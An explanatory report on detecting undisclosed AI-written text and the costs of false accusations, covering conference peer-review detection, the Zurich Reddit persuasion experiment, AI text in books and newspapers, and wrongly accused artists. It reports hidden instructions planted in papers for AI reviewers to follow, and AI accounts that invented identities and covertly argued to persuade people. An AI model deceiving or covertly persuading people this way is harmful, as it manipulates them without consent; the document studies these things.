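Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, explain why a style cue gives no such protection. A cue may be rare among reviewers but common in one person's writing, and a test based on it will then repeatedly flag that person's own writing as AI. People's style also changes, partly because they read AI text, so old reviews don't reliably show how human reviewers write now. Pangram's excellent results on old reviews are therefore less reassuring.

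A detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 human reviews would make about five false accusations in 53,000 reviews, whereas ICML's 1 in 10,000 is the chance of making even one false accusation across all the reviews.

The phrases show that a model read the paper and contributed text to the review, but not whether the reviewer also read the paper or whose opinion the review expressed. This evidence was enough for ICML because the rule banned all AI use, but it could not have enforced a rule that let reviewers polish their reviews with AI.

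Reviewers could also easily evade the test by rewriting the chatbot's answer or removing the hidden instruction. The method was public for most of the reviewing period, so they could have known about it. Models did not always follow the instruction, though most did so more than 80% of the time in the organisers' trials.

NeurIPS used hidden instructions later in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the computer scientist Sören Auer says he at first rejected a paper because he found an instruction in it and thought the authors had planted it. He changed his mind after finding another in a second paper. The phrases at NeurIPS included "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. Unless the organisers chose phrases at random for each paper, as ICML did, finding one in a review would be much weaker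 evidence of AI use. The NeurIPS organisers declined to discuss the details.

### Why the two conferences' rates are not comparable

Pangram rated 21% of ICLR's reviews as fully AI-generated, while ICML's organisers caught AI use in about 1% of all reviews. These figures do not show that AI use was 20 times as common at ICLR. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of estimating AI use at ICML.

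| Measure at ICML 2026 | No AI allowed | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram rated AI-generated or mixed | 47.8% | 63.0% |

The right-hand column shows that the hidden phrases miss most AI use. Reviewers in that group were allowed to use AI and had little reason to hide it, and 91.5% of those surveyed said they had used it, yet only 2.9% of reviews contained the phrases. Reviewers who ask a chatbot to explain a theorem, or to correct the grammar of a finished review without uploading the paper, won't have the phrases in their reviews. The test mainly detects people who copy a chatbot's answer without much editing.

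Pangram's figure under the no-AI rule is twice the survey's, which is harder to explain. Some reviewers may not have admitted breaking the rule, even anonymously, and the survey excluded those the organisers had already caught. Pangram may also wrongly flag human reviews from 2026 more often than those from before ChatGPT. The survey counts people and Pangram counts reviews, so the figures would differ somewhat even if both methods were perfect.

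The conferences' rates are much closer when measured with the same detector. Pangram detected some AI involvement in just over half of ICLR's reviews and in 48% of the ICML reviews written under the no-AI rule. The comparison is still rough because the two analyses sorted reviews into different categories.

At ICLR, reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, which Emi took as a sign that reviewers had left the judgement to the model. But reviewers who use AI may be more lenient anyway. When ICML randomly moved some papers from its looser rule on AI use to its stricter one, AI use fell by Pangram's estimate, and the average scores were almost identical at 3.32 and 3.31. The stricter rule may mostly have reduced the number of reviewers who used AI for polishing, so the experiment doesn't rule out Emi's explanation for reviews that a model wrote entirely.

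### How well reviewers and editors recognise AI writing

There seems to be no published test of how often authors are right about whether AI was used to review their papers. The closest evidence comes from experts judging scientific abstracts. For *Confidence without consensus* (2026), Hack, Resnik and colleagues had three models each write new abstracts for 15 published urology studies. Eight urologists then judged these 45 abstracts and the 15 human-written originals without knowing which were which.

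The urologists caught 49.3% of the AI abstracts and wrongly flagged 37.6% of the human ones. Their verdict of "AI" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, as weak as the verdicts on LinkedIn posts described earlier. They caught 56.8% of the abstracts by GPT-5.5 but only 40.0% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, barely more than the share of human abstracts they flagged.

Confident urologists were no more accurate than hesitant ones. The urologists also agreed with one another no more often than chance would predict, so a majority vote would have drawn on very little shared knowledge. The panel was small and only one member held a senior post, but results in other specialties have often been poor too. Hack and colleagues cite a similar study in ear, nose and throat medicine that found 44.7% accuracy, and another in which experienced editorial board members did no better than chance with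 essays. Some earlier studies of abstracts, however, found moderate accuracy.

An author reading a review has more evidence than these urologists had, because the author can tell when it criticises something the paper doesn't contain, which an outsider might find convincing. That advantage depends on the model making mistakes or writing vaguely, and current models can review papers well. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they used. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know which reviews were by AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

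Low quality is therefore a poor sign of AI use in general, though it may still point to careless use. ICML's area chairs rated reviews of papers under the looser rule slightly higher than reviews of papers under the no-AI rule. This seems to be partly because reviews under the looser rule were longer.

### From complaints to a count

Authors' public complaints covered only a tiny fraction of the 15,899 ICLR reviews that Pangram rated fully AI-generated. One hundred correct complaints, each about a different review, would have covered about 0.6% of them.

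The complaints were probably also a biased sample. Authors have more reason to scrutinise and report a harsh review than one that recommends acceptance, but Emi found that AI-generated reviews tended to give higher scores. Nobody could have told from the complaints whether AI had written 2% or 20% of the reviews.

The authors' suspicions mattered because they led Pangram to measure the problem. Neubig made his offer because of the reviews he had received, and Pangram ran its scan in response. It didn't need the organisers' help because ICLR makes its reviews public. At a conference that keeps reviews private, Neubig could have run a detector on the ones he received but not on everyone else's.

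## What audiences fail to notice

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI content. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it ended, and the moderators told the members on April 26, 2025.

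Most cases of undisclosed AI involvement become public because somebody noticed them, so they are poor evidence of what people miss. In this case, the people responsible disclosed it themselves by handing over a list of their accounts.

### The r/changemyview experiment

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft summary, describes how they randomly assigned each new post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, they also saw another model's guesses at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas.

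In each case the software generated 16 candidate replies and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account then posted the winner, typically about 15 minutes after the original post. A researcher read every comment to check that it was not harmful.

Personalised replies earned deltas 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, replies from the further-trained model 9%, and human replies about 3%. The comparison probably favours the models, because each AI comment was chosen over 15 others, while the human figure includes every direct reply. A delta also records a concession made in a thread, which may not last. The university has said that the results will not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

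Published counts of the comments differ. In the researchers' draft, 1,061 posts received a comment, and 478 remained in the analysis after the researchers dropped those that had disappeared from the forum. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses an archive of 1,532 comments that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* puts the total at more than 1,700.

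Repeated comments in the same thread can't explain much of the difference, since the 1,532 comments came from 1,515 threads. But the draft's count may be incomplete, because it described the experiment as still running. The archive also includes comments from five Reddit forums. The highest figure may include comments that no longer existed when the moderators compiled the archive, though no source confirms this.

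### Silence on the forum

According to the draft, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The researchers took this as further evidence that people struggle to tell AI text from human text.

The forum's rules make the silence less informative. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators had to explain that Rule 3 did not stop members from discussing the fake accounts in the announcement thread. Members evidently had reason to think that such accusations would normally break the rule. They could report a suspicious comment privately, but the researchers would not have seen the report. Moderators may also have deleted some public accusations before the researchers read the threads.

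Readers could have suspected many more comments than they publicly accused. If they had accused 0.3% of the 1,061 comments, there would have been only about a 4% chance of seeing no accusations, so the true rate of public accusation was probably below 0.3%. But if only one suspicion in 50 led to an accusation that stayed visible, readers could have suspected as many as roughly 15% of the comments. The one-in-50 figure is invented, and nobody surveyed the members about what they had thought at the time.

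Some users may have had private suspicions, but the moderators learned about the experiment from the researchers' message in March. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, raise the possibility that some of the users who replied to the accounts were also bots, in which case their failure to voice suspicion is not evidence about human readers.

Reddit itself appears to have done better than its users. Alpert and Adams report that it removed 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), and the other 13 were still active when the moderators made their announcement. The order of events is partly unclear, but at least some removals came before the public disclosure, since the list that the researchers gave the moderators already distinguished active accounts from removed ones.

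Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company had detected many of the fake accounts but had not known about the experiment until afterwards. Both statements can be true if Reddit removed the accounts one by one without realising that they belonged together. It is unclear how Reddit detected them. A platform can check login records and posting patterns that users can't see, so the removals don't show that the comments sounded artificial. If user reports prompted some of the removals, users noticed more than their public silence suggests.

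### Clues spread over 1,500 threads

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label the tactics in each archived comment. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience of trauma. Examples in the moderators' announcement include a rape victim, an abuse counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. About 75% of the comments appealed to outside sources such as laws or research, 65% appealed to personal experience, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the other person.

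In earlier studies of human arguments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI comments had a distinctive rhetorical signature. Part of the contrast may come from the forum's rules, which require direct replies to challenge the post but allow later replies to agree. Most of the AI comments were direct replies, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare them with human comments in the same threads.

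Even if the AI comments shared a telltale pattern, it would have been hard for members to see. A member who read one well-argued comment that appealed to personal experience had no reason to find it odd, since people go to the forum for such arguments. The pattern becomes visible only when someone reads many of the comments together.

The invented identities were also easier to detect across several comments than in one. The archive contains 657 comments in which 33 accounts claimed an identity, an average of about 20 per account. Anyone who opened an account's history could have checked whether it claimed to be a counsellor in one thread and something incompatible in another. But the accounts rarely commented twice in a thread, so a member who read only that thread would normally have seen one claim, with nothing to compare it to.

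### Books with AI text

The Zurich researchers knew which comments were AI-written because they had posted them. Researchers studying books and newspapers have to estimate the amount of AI text with a detector, which makes some mistakes.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* covers 14,419 self-published genre novels that appeared on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues drew a random sample, stratified by genre and release date, from books with some sales activity. They obtained the full texts and ran each chapter through Pangram.

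| Share of the text flagged | Share of books | Share of sales around launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% |

None of the books included a statement about whether they contained AI text. The middle row is the least certain, because one false alarm anywhere in a human-written novel puts the novel there. The bottom row depends less on single false alarms, and even with a stricter cutoff of 50% it would include 15% of the books.

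Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much AI text readers could have noticed, but they did not count readers' accusations, so their study does not show how much readers did notice. The closest figure comes from Dibia's sample, in which 4.4% of critical Amazon reviews alleged AI authorship, but those reviews were of bestsellers in other categories.

Coverage might be low partly because books with substantial AI text sold only about half as many copies, on average, as books with none, so fewer people had a chance to notice anything. Among the best-selling 5% of the sample, about 77 books had substantial AI text. An audience that caught all of them would still have found less than 3% of the 2,880 books with substantial AI text in the sample.

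Large sales don't guarantee exposure either. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the most successful book with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies in its first year. The titles are anonymous, so it is unclear whether any of its buyers complained. Prolific authors can also divide their books among pen names, which hides the rapid publication that made a Goodreads reviewer suspicious of Lena McDonald.

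Readers may dislike a book without guessing why it is bad. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a study by Reimers and Waldfogel in which books whose previews a detector flagged as AI had lower ratings and sales than other books. If AI caused the faults that readers disliked, their ratings reflected its use even when they never mentioned it. But a low rating does not show that AI was used, because human authors write bad books too.

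### AI text in newspapers

The newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues covered three months in the summer of 2025, and Pangram flagged 17,059 of 186,507 articles. False alarms probably explain little of this total. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT, and the same error rate would produce about 190 flags in the audit.

The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI use and two had a policy against it. The researchers found no public policy for the other 186. Most readers therefore could not have learned about the AI use from the article or worked out whether it broke a rule.

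Some of the articles contained errors that a careful reader might have caught, though few readers would recognise that a quotation from a local official was invented. Russell and colleagues checked 200 articles for false claims typical of language models, such as invented quotations or wrong statistics. They found at least one in 41 of the 100 articles that Pangram had rated AI-generated and in five of the 100 it had rated human.

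The AI text was also more common where fewer people would see it. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports had the highest rate of any subject, and readers have little reason to check them for signs of AI.

Russell and colleagues did not count reader complaints either. But for coverage to reach even 50%, readers would have had to correctly identify about 90 articles a day for three months. The known newspaper cases are far fewer, although some complaints to editors may never have become public.

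### Influence without recognisable AI text

Detectors and attentive readers both depend on traces of AI use in the finished work, and there may be none if a person writes up a model's argument in their own words. In a study by Rajendhran and colleagues, Pangram rarely flagged stories that people wrote from AI-generated outlines. In a related case from the newspaper audit, Pangram rated an article as human-written but a quotation in it as AI-generated. The reporter may not have known that the source had used a chatbot, and readers were even less likely to find out.

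A chatbot can also influence people who know they are using one but have not been told its purpose. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) warns that chatbots can work undisclosed advertising into their answers, and reports that many participants in the pair's research said the AI had affected their decisions.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert political argument over a longer period. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was meant to. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

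After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.04, although adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce that error.

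The abstract does not report whether participants noticed the covert arguments. They may have spotted the bias and resisted it, but the effect could also be small if they missed it completely, because the chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up and may have had few chances to argue. Everyone in the third group heard the case in an open conversation, so the difference between 1 and 21 points reflects the amount of persuasion as well as its secrecy.

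In the Zurich experiment, posters on r/changemyview were asking for counterarguments to their views, but they didn't know that a model was supplying the arguments.

| Setting | Did people know AI was involved? | Did people know the aim was to persuade them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/changemyview | No | Yes | Deltas for 9–18% of AI comments and about 3% of human ones |
| Covert chatbot | Yes | No | 1-point change |
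| Open conversation with a chatbot | Yes | Yes | 21-point change |

The results use different measures, so the size of the effect on Reddit can't be compared with the other two. But the covert chatbot's weak effect offers little reassurance about undisclosed accounts on a forum. Velez and colleagues argue that the risk is smaller than survey experiments suggest because a chatbot can't force its users into a political conversation. An account on r/changemyview can join a conversation that has already begun.

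Knowing the purpose of a message may matter more than knowing that AI wrote it. Russell and colleagues cite research in which labeling a text as AI-written often did not make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), by contrast, reports an experiment in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent did reduce persuasion. Before the chat, participants in one version saw a card that stated this intent and gave the chatbot's exact instructions. The researchers chose political issues on which AI had already proved persuasive, so disclosure may reduce persuasion less on other issues.

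A reader who looks only for AI wording would not find that intent. Users of a covertly biased chatbot would have particular trouble because each has a private conversation, so they can't discuss the same strange passage as two readers of a novel can. Velez and colleagues needed random assignment and thousands of participants to measure the one-point change, and no user could have noticed it in their own opinions.

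### Estimating what nobody reported

A list of known cases cannot give the coverage, however long it is, because the total includes the items that nobody noticed.

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. The method, called capture–recapture, also works with two lists of AI-written items. Suppose readers of a group of newspapers flag 60 items, a separate audit of the same newspapers flags 200, and 12 items are on both lists. The audit found 12 of the readers' 60 items, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all the AI items, its 200 flags imply a total of 1,000. As a formula,

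estimated total = (readers' items × audit's items) / items on both lists = (60 × 200) / 12 = 1,000.

On this estimate, the readers found 60 of 1,000 items, or 6%. Because the overlap is only 12 items, the total could range from roughly 600 to 1,700 through chance alone.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change an item's chance of being on the other. In practice, both methods tend to catch careless users. Pasting in a chatbot's answer without editing may leave a remark for readers to find and plenty of typical wording for a detector, while rewriting the answer makes detection harder for both. The lists therefore overlap more than they would if the methods were independent, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimated total is too low.

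Suppose there are 1,000 items, half by careless users and half by careful ones. Readers catch 10% of the careless items and 2% of the careful ones, or 50 + 10 = 60. The audit catches 36% and 4%, or 180 + 20 = 200. Both lists are as long as before, but the expected overlap is now 500 × 0.10 × 0.36 + 500 × 0.02 × 0.04 = 18.4. The formula gives a total of 60 × 200 / 18.4, or about 650, so the readers' coverage appears to be 9% when it is 6%.

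In general, if *N* is the true total, and *r* and *a* are an item's chances of being caught by readers and by the audit, the estimate will be close to

*N* / [1 + cov(*r*, *a*) / (mean *r* × mean *a*)].

The covariance, cov(*r*, *a*), is positive when the items readers are more likely to catch are also the ones the audit is more likely to catch. In the example it is 0.0064, and the product of the means is 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.012, so the estimate is 1,000 / 1.53.

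The error can be much larger if some items are invisible to both methods.

| AI items that really exist | On both lists | Estimated total | Readers' real coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, with independent methods | 12 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 1,000, half of them by careful users | about 18 | about 650 | 6% |
| 3,000, of which neither method can catch 2,000 | 12 | 1,000 | 2% |

The 2,000 invisible items in the bottom row don't change any of the three numbers in the formula. They could be articles in which a person reworded a model's ideas, and no amount of data from the same two methods would reveal them.

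Other problems push the estimate upwards. If 50 of the audit's 200 flags are false alarms on human articles and the 12 shared items are genuine, the correct calculation is 60 × 150 / 12, or 750. The estimate is also too high if readers and the audit tend to catch different kinds of item. For example, readers might mostly find invented facts in human-sounding prose, while the detector mostly finds typical chatbot wording. Investigators would have to verify the flags and check what kinds of item each method finds before deciding whether the estimate is too high or too low.

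The bias from careless users disappears if the audit is equally likely to catch every AI item, because the covariance is then zero. Detectors fail this condition because they catch some kinds of AI text much more often than others. A random sample of articles whose authors all provided drafts and version histories would come closer, though authors could refuse or fabricate the evidence.

Russell and colleagues released links to the articles in their audit, so other researchers could compare Pangram's flags with readers' complaints about the same newspapers. Only the original research team could do this for the self-published novels, because nobody else knows which books it flagged.

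## What false accusations cost

David Revoy draws fantasy comics and has shared his art online for more than 20 years. He publishes time-lapse recordings of himself drawing, yet viewers keep telling him that AI made his comics. Revoy's *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (2026) collects dozens of comments from people on Reddit, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook who accuse him of using AI or wonder whether he did. He writes that the comments are "getting stronger".

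In *Frequent A.I Questions*, Revoy responds to the usual accusations of using AI, which cite badly drawn hands, yellow tones, a technique that varies between pictures and the speed at which he publishes. Some people mistook a picture's text description for the prompt that generated it. Revoy says he has written such descriptions since 2017 for people who can't see a picture well or have a slow connection. He admits that the hands are badly drawn. For the yellow tones, he links to a 2005 illustration, made long before today's image generators. It shows that the colouring is his own habit, though only the recordings can show how he made a recent comic.

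In *Artificial Inteligence*, Revoy says that companies used hundreds or thousands of his pictures as training data, and he thinks this is why his work looks like AI art. If he is right, his style is almost no evidence that he used AI, because his pictures would have yellow tones either way.

The recordings may well convince the people who watch them, but a weekly comic keeps reaching new readers who have never seen one. If each episode had a 2% chance of drawing a false accusation, a year of 52 episodes would have a 65% chance of drawing at least one.

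### A file that the moderators did not want

In December 2022, moderators of r/Art, a Reddit forum with 22 million members, removed "a muse in warzone" by Ben Moran, a digital artist in Vietnam, and banned Moran under their rule against AI art. According to Vice's *‘I Don’t Believe You’*, Moran denied using AI and offered to send the moderators the layered Photoshop file. A moderator replied, "I don't believe you", and added that even if Moran had painted the picture, it didn't matter, because it looked so much like AI. The moderator advised Moran to find a different style.

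By that reasoning, no file could have helped Moran. Moran told Vice that the picture was a studio commission, which a colleague had started and Moran spent about 100 hours completing. Artnet News reports that it was meant for a book cover and was not AI-generated.

Other artists reposted the picture in support, and a YouTube video about the dispute drew nearly 365,000 views. The publicity may have made the moderators less willing to reconsider. Outsiders flooded the forum, which closed to the public for most of a day, and another moderator told Vice that reversing the decision would let "online trolls" run the community. Moran remained banned and heard nothing more from the moderators, according to Hyperallergic's *Artist Banned From Subreddit Over Work Resembling AI Art*.

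The Japanese illustrator Rui Araizumi had more success with similar evidence. In August 2023, Araizumi posted pictures drawn in an unfamiliar style, and users alleged that a booklet on sale at Comiket, a Tokyo comics fair, contained AI art. Araizumi published videos of the work in progress and screenshots of the separate layers. Automaton's *Famous Japanese illustrator accused of using AI generated art* (2023) treats these as proof that the charge was false.

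An accuser who withdraws the claim can't undo all the harm. A YouTuber accused Nestor Ossandón, an artist for the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, of using AI because "something" felt off. EN World's *WotC Updates D&D's AI Policy After YouTuber's False Accusations* reports that the YouTuber deleted the video after it had reached a wide audience. People who had already watched it might not learn that the accusation was false.

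### Proving that no AI was used

Revoy, Moran and Araizumi all had files to show, but many honest people don't. A Chinese internet user named Tang posted a 200-word comment about part-time work and learning to drive. The platform's software flagged it as AI text without the required label, so the platform hid it and banned Tang for a day. Tang denied using AI and sued for breach of contract.

China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing* reports that the Beijing Internet Court said users should normally provide some evidence of human authorship, such as manuscripts or source files, but that Tang could not reasonably do so for a comment written on the spot. Because the platform controlled the detector, it had to explain the detector's finding, and it did not do so adequately. Its human reviewers had looked for strongly human emotion, a standard the court called unscientific. The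 court ordered the platform to restore the comment and delete its record of the violation. To rule this way, the court had to find only that the platform lacked good grounds for the penalty, not that Tang had written the comment unaided.

Without such a rule, an honest person who has no files can be worse off when audiences start to expect files. The table shows this with invented figures, assuming that an observer initially thinks an artist is equally likely to have used AI or not.

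| Evidence | Honest artists who can supply it | AI users who can supply it | Probability of human work if supplied | Probability of human work if not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings or layered files | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| The same, once fakes are easy | 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| A badge that anyone can claim | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, an honest artist who can't supply files falls from 50% to 30%. The second row may already apply to some recordings. In July 2024 a forum user posted about a model that generates a step-by-step painting video from a finished picture (lolozori (2024), in *Paints-undo AI can generate step-by step timelapes*). As such tools improve, Revoy's honest recordings will persuade fewer strangers.

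### Lost work and lower ratings

People suspected of using AI can lose work even if nobody accuses them publicly. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three experiments in which American participants assessed fictional freelance writers. Each participant saw four profiles, each with a name, a photograph and a press release. People had written all the press releases, so every suspicion of AI use was wrong. To make half of the press releases sound more like AI, the researchers had altered three sentences in each and swapped common words for rarer ones, changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers", for example.

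The 940 participants included in the analysis knew that the freelancers might have used AI. They rated each press release from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated", judged its quality, and said how likely they would be to hire the writer, from 0 to 100. The average likelihood of hiring fell from about 75 for writers they were sure had not used AI to about 40 for writers they were sure had. Quality ratings fell too.

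Suspicion probably did not cause the whole 35-point drop. Kadoma and colleagues measured suspicion rather than assigning it at random, so a participant who disliked a press release may have both called it AI-generated and declined to hire its writer. In two of the experiments, the altered press releases got lower quality ratings even among equally suspicious participants, which suggests that the writing also mattered. Telling randomly chosen participants that a text was AI-written would separate the two causes. Kadoma and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind on email, in which recipients trusted the writer less after learning that AI had helped.

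This doesn't contradict the research described earlier, in which AI labels often didn't change how persuasive a text was. A reader can find an argument just as convincing and still think less of the person who submitted it.

Jerry Falade lost his book deal and Kathryn O'Connor Mertens reportedly lost her agent after being accused of using AI, though nobody has established that AI wrote either book. Mohr's *The AI Witch Hunts Have Started* describes an author who had paid $300 for a cover and loved it, but was afraid to use it because so many people thought it looked AI-generated. The designer denied using AI. If the denial was true, a false suspicion cost the author $300 and led to public calls to report the designer for misleading clients.

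Wall reports that Mia Ballard, the author of *Shy Girl*, told *The New York Times* that her mental health was "at an all time low". She also said that her name was ruined "for something I didn't even personally do". Her account remains unverified, but even proof that she wrote every word would not undo the damage from criticism of her writing. Plagiarism Today's *Book Publishers Have a Major AI Problem* (2026) quotes the Reddit post that helped start the controversy: "If it isn't AI, she's a terrible writer."

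### Whom people suspect

Kadoma and colleagues also used names and photographs to indicate gender, race or nationality, so they could test whether participants suspected some groups more than others.

| Comparison | Share suspected of using AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% | Significant, with the gap appearing mainly in the altered texts |
| White and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% | No significant difference |
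| East Asian and White American men | 42.0% and 35.1% | Significant at first, but not in a fuller model that included writing style |

The researchers had expected participants to suspect men more, because people associate men with technology. The differences between groups are modest and may not be stable. The White men had the same two names in all three experiments, yet the share suspected of using AI ranged from 35.1% to 42.2%. That variation is about as large as the differences between groups, although each experiment had different participants and a different comparison group.

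Once participants suspected a writer, the penalty was about the same for every group. A gap of seven percentage points in suspicion, multiplied by a penalty of at most 35 points, would lower a group's average hiring score by about 2.4 points out of 100. Each person under suspicion would lose much more than that average.

These experiments paired the same kinds of press release with different names and faces, so they tested reactions to the names and faces and not to the prose of someone writing in a second language. Readers could suspect such a writer of using AI either for making mistakes or for writing the formal, correct English learned from textbooks, since readers have taken both bad and faultless grammar as signs of AI.

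AI-text detectors analyze only the text they are given, so any bias has to come from the writing. Westenberg's *The AI writing witchhunt is idiotic* cites a 2023 Stanford finding that detectors disproportionately flagged non-native English speakers, whose sentences tended to be simpler and word choices more predictable. That finding is a reason to test current detectors on such writers, but it doesn't establish those detectors' error rates. Westenberg, who is autistic, says that detectors also disadvantage neurodivergent writers, but cites no study of this. Kadoma's comparisons don't settle whether readers unfairly suspect writers from regions where English has its own conventions, such as West Africa.

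Fluent writing can also prompt accusations of AI use. In *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?*, Mingay (2026) describes submitting a paper with a colleague in the Maldives to an education journal. The editor said that detection software had judged it mostly AI-written, citing its "unusually high fluency" and sentences of similar length. Mingay denied using AI, but the journal rejected the paper. The editor had at one point called it by the title of an unrelated study, so he may have checked the wrong manuscript. Mingay worries that journals will penalise second-language authors who use legitimate editing tools.

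A post in the EN World thread *Allegations of AI Usage Cause unnecessary Controversy* quotes the developer of one image detector, who warned that the tool tended to mistake automated brushes for signs of AI. Many professional digital painters use such brushes.

People repeat a detector's mistakes as their own findings. Willison (2024) quotes the artist Johanna Tarkela, who objected that "some 'detection site'" had called her work machine-generated and that people were repeating the claim as fact. Anyone who relies on a biased detector will accuse people unfairly, even if they aren't biased themselves.

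### Planted errors, recordings and badges

Revoy now records every step of his process "because of the constant accusations". Mohr advises authors to keep copies of their drafts at every stage and to write a policy on what they will use AI for. Keeping these records takes time and storage, but an independent examiner could use them as evidence.

Other advice would make writing worse. Mohr has seen many posts telling authors to leave in typos and grammatical errors to prove that a person wrote the book, and angrily rejects this advice. Leaving errors in is also poor protection, because anyone can ask a chatbot to add typos. Mingay foresees authors using AI to "de-polish" articles they wrote themselves, which would add AI involvement to work that had none.

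Some authors are afraid to use punctuation that readers associate with chatbots. Avoiding it may protect them, but it can harm human authors who still use it by making their work look more suspicious. Suppose em dashes appear in 60% of AI novels and 40% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If half of the human authors who use them stop, the figure for human novels falls to 20% and the ratio rises to 3. If readers initially thought a novel was 10% likely to involve AI, seeing em dashes would then raise that probability to 25% rather than 14%.

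Not every adaptation is a loss. In *My brushstrokes against AI-art*, Revoy reluctantly admits that pressure from AI images has pushed him towards more visible brushwork and a stronger personal style.

Authors can also register for a badge from the Authors Guild or the Society of Authors that says a person wrote their book. Westenberg points out that both schemes rely on the author's word, so an author who secretly used AI can claim a badge too. Registration costs money, and some honest authors have never heard of the schemes. Westenberg fears that readers will begin to doubt books without a badge. They shouldn't, because a missing badge is not evidence of AI use if honest authors and AI users are equally likely to have one, as the table above shows.

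Wall warns that distrust also leads people to hide their AI use. The hiring experiment suggests that a freelancer who admits to using AI for a minor task may face the same penalty as one suspected of generating everything, which gives freelancers a reason not to disclose it.

### Lawsuits over accusations

The best-documented defamation claim over an accusation of AI use comes from Haishan Yang, a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled. The university found that Yang had used AI on an August 2024 exam that prohibited it. He denies this, but the accusation has not been established as false.

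*Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (LCW, 2025) reports that Yang's graders compared his answers with ChatGPT's and found near-identical examples and phrasing. A panel of five unanimously decided that he had more likely than not used AI. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) explains that the panel cited Yang's irrelevant sources, his inconsistent testimony and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, and did not rely on detection software. The graders' ability is weak support unless somebody has tested it. Yang was expelled and lost his student immigration status as a result.

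TechSpot reports that Yang sought $760,000 for defamation. No ruling on that claim seems to have been reported, and some of his lawsuits were still open in February 2026. He has lost two other cases. In October 2025, a federal court dismissed his claim that the hearing was unfair, and in February 2026, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion. It asked whether substantial evidence supported the panel's finding and did not decide for itself whether Yang had used AI.

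Defamation suits are difficult for authors falsely accused of using AI. American plaintiffs generally have to prove that a statement on a matter of public concern was false, which here means proving that they did not use AI. A reader who writes only that a book "sounds like ChatGPT" may also be able to defend the remark as opinion. Tang's contract claim avoided both problems because Tang had an agreement with the platform and the platform had to justify its penalty, but authors have no such agreement with strangers on Reddit.

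Other legal threats are harder to assess. Ballard said she was planning legal action over *Shy Girl*, and Mohr says that authors whose work was judged AI-generated are suing editors, but names no case. Even a successful suit may not settle who wrote what. Westenberg recalls that Alexandre Dumas won a libel case over an 1845 pamphlet that accused him of running a novel factory, although nobody seriously disputed that he used collaborators.

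### When an accusation is worth making

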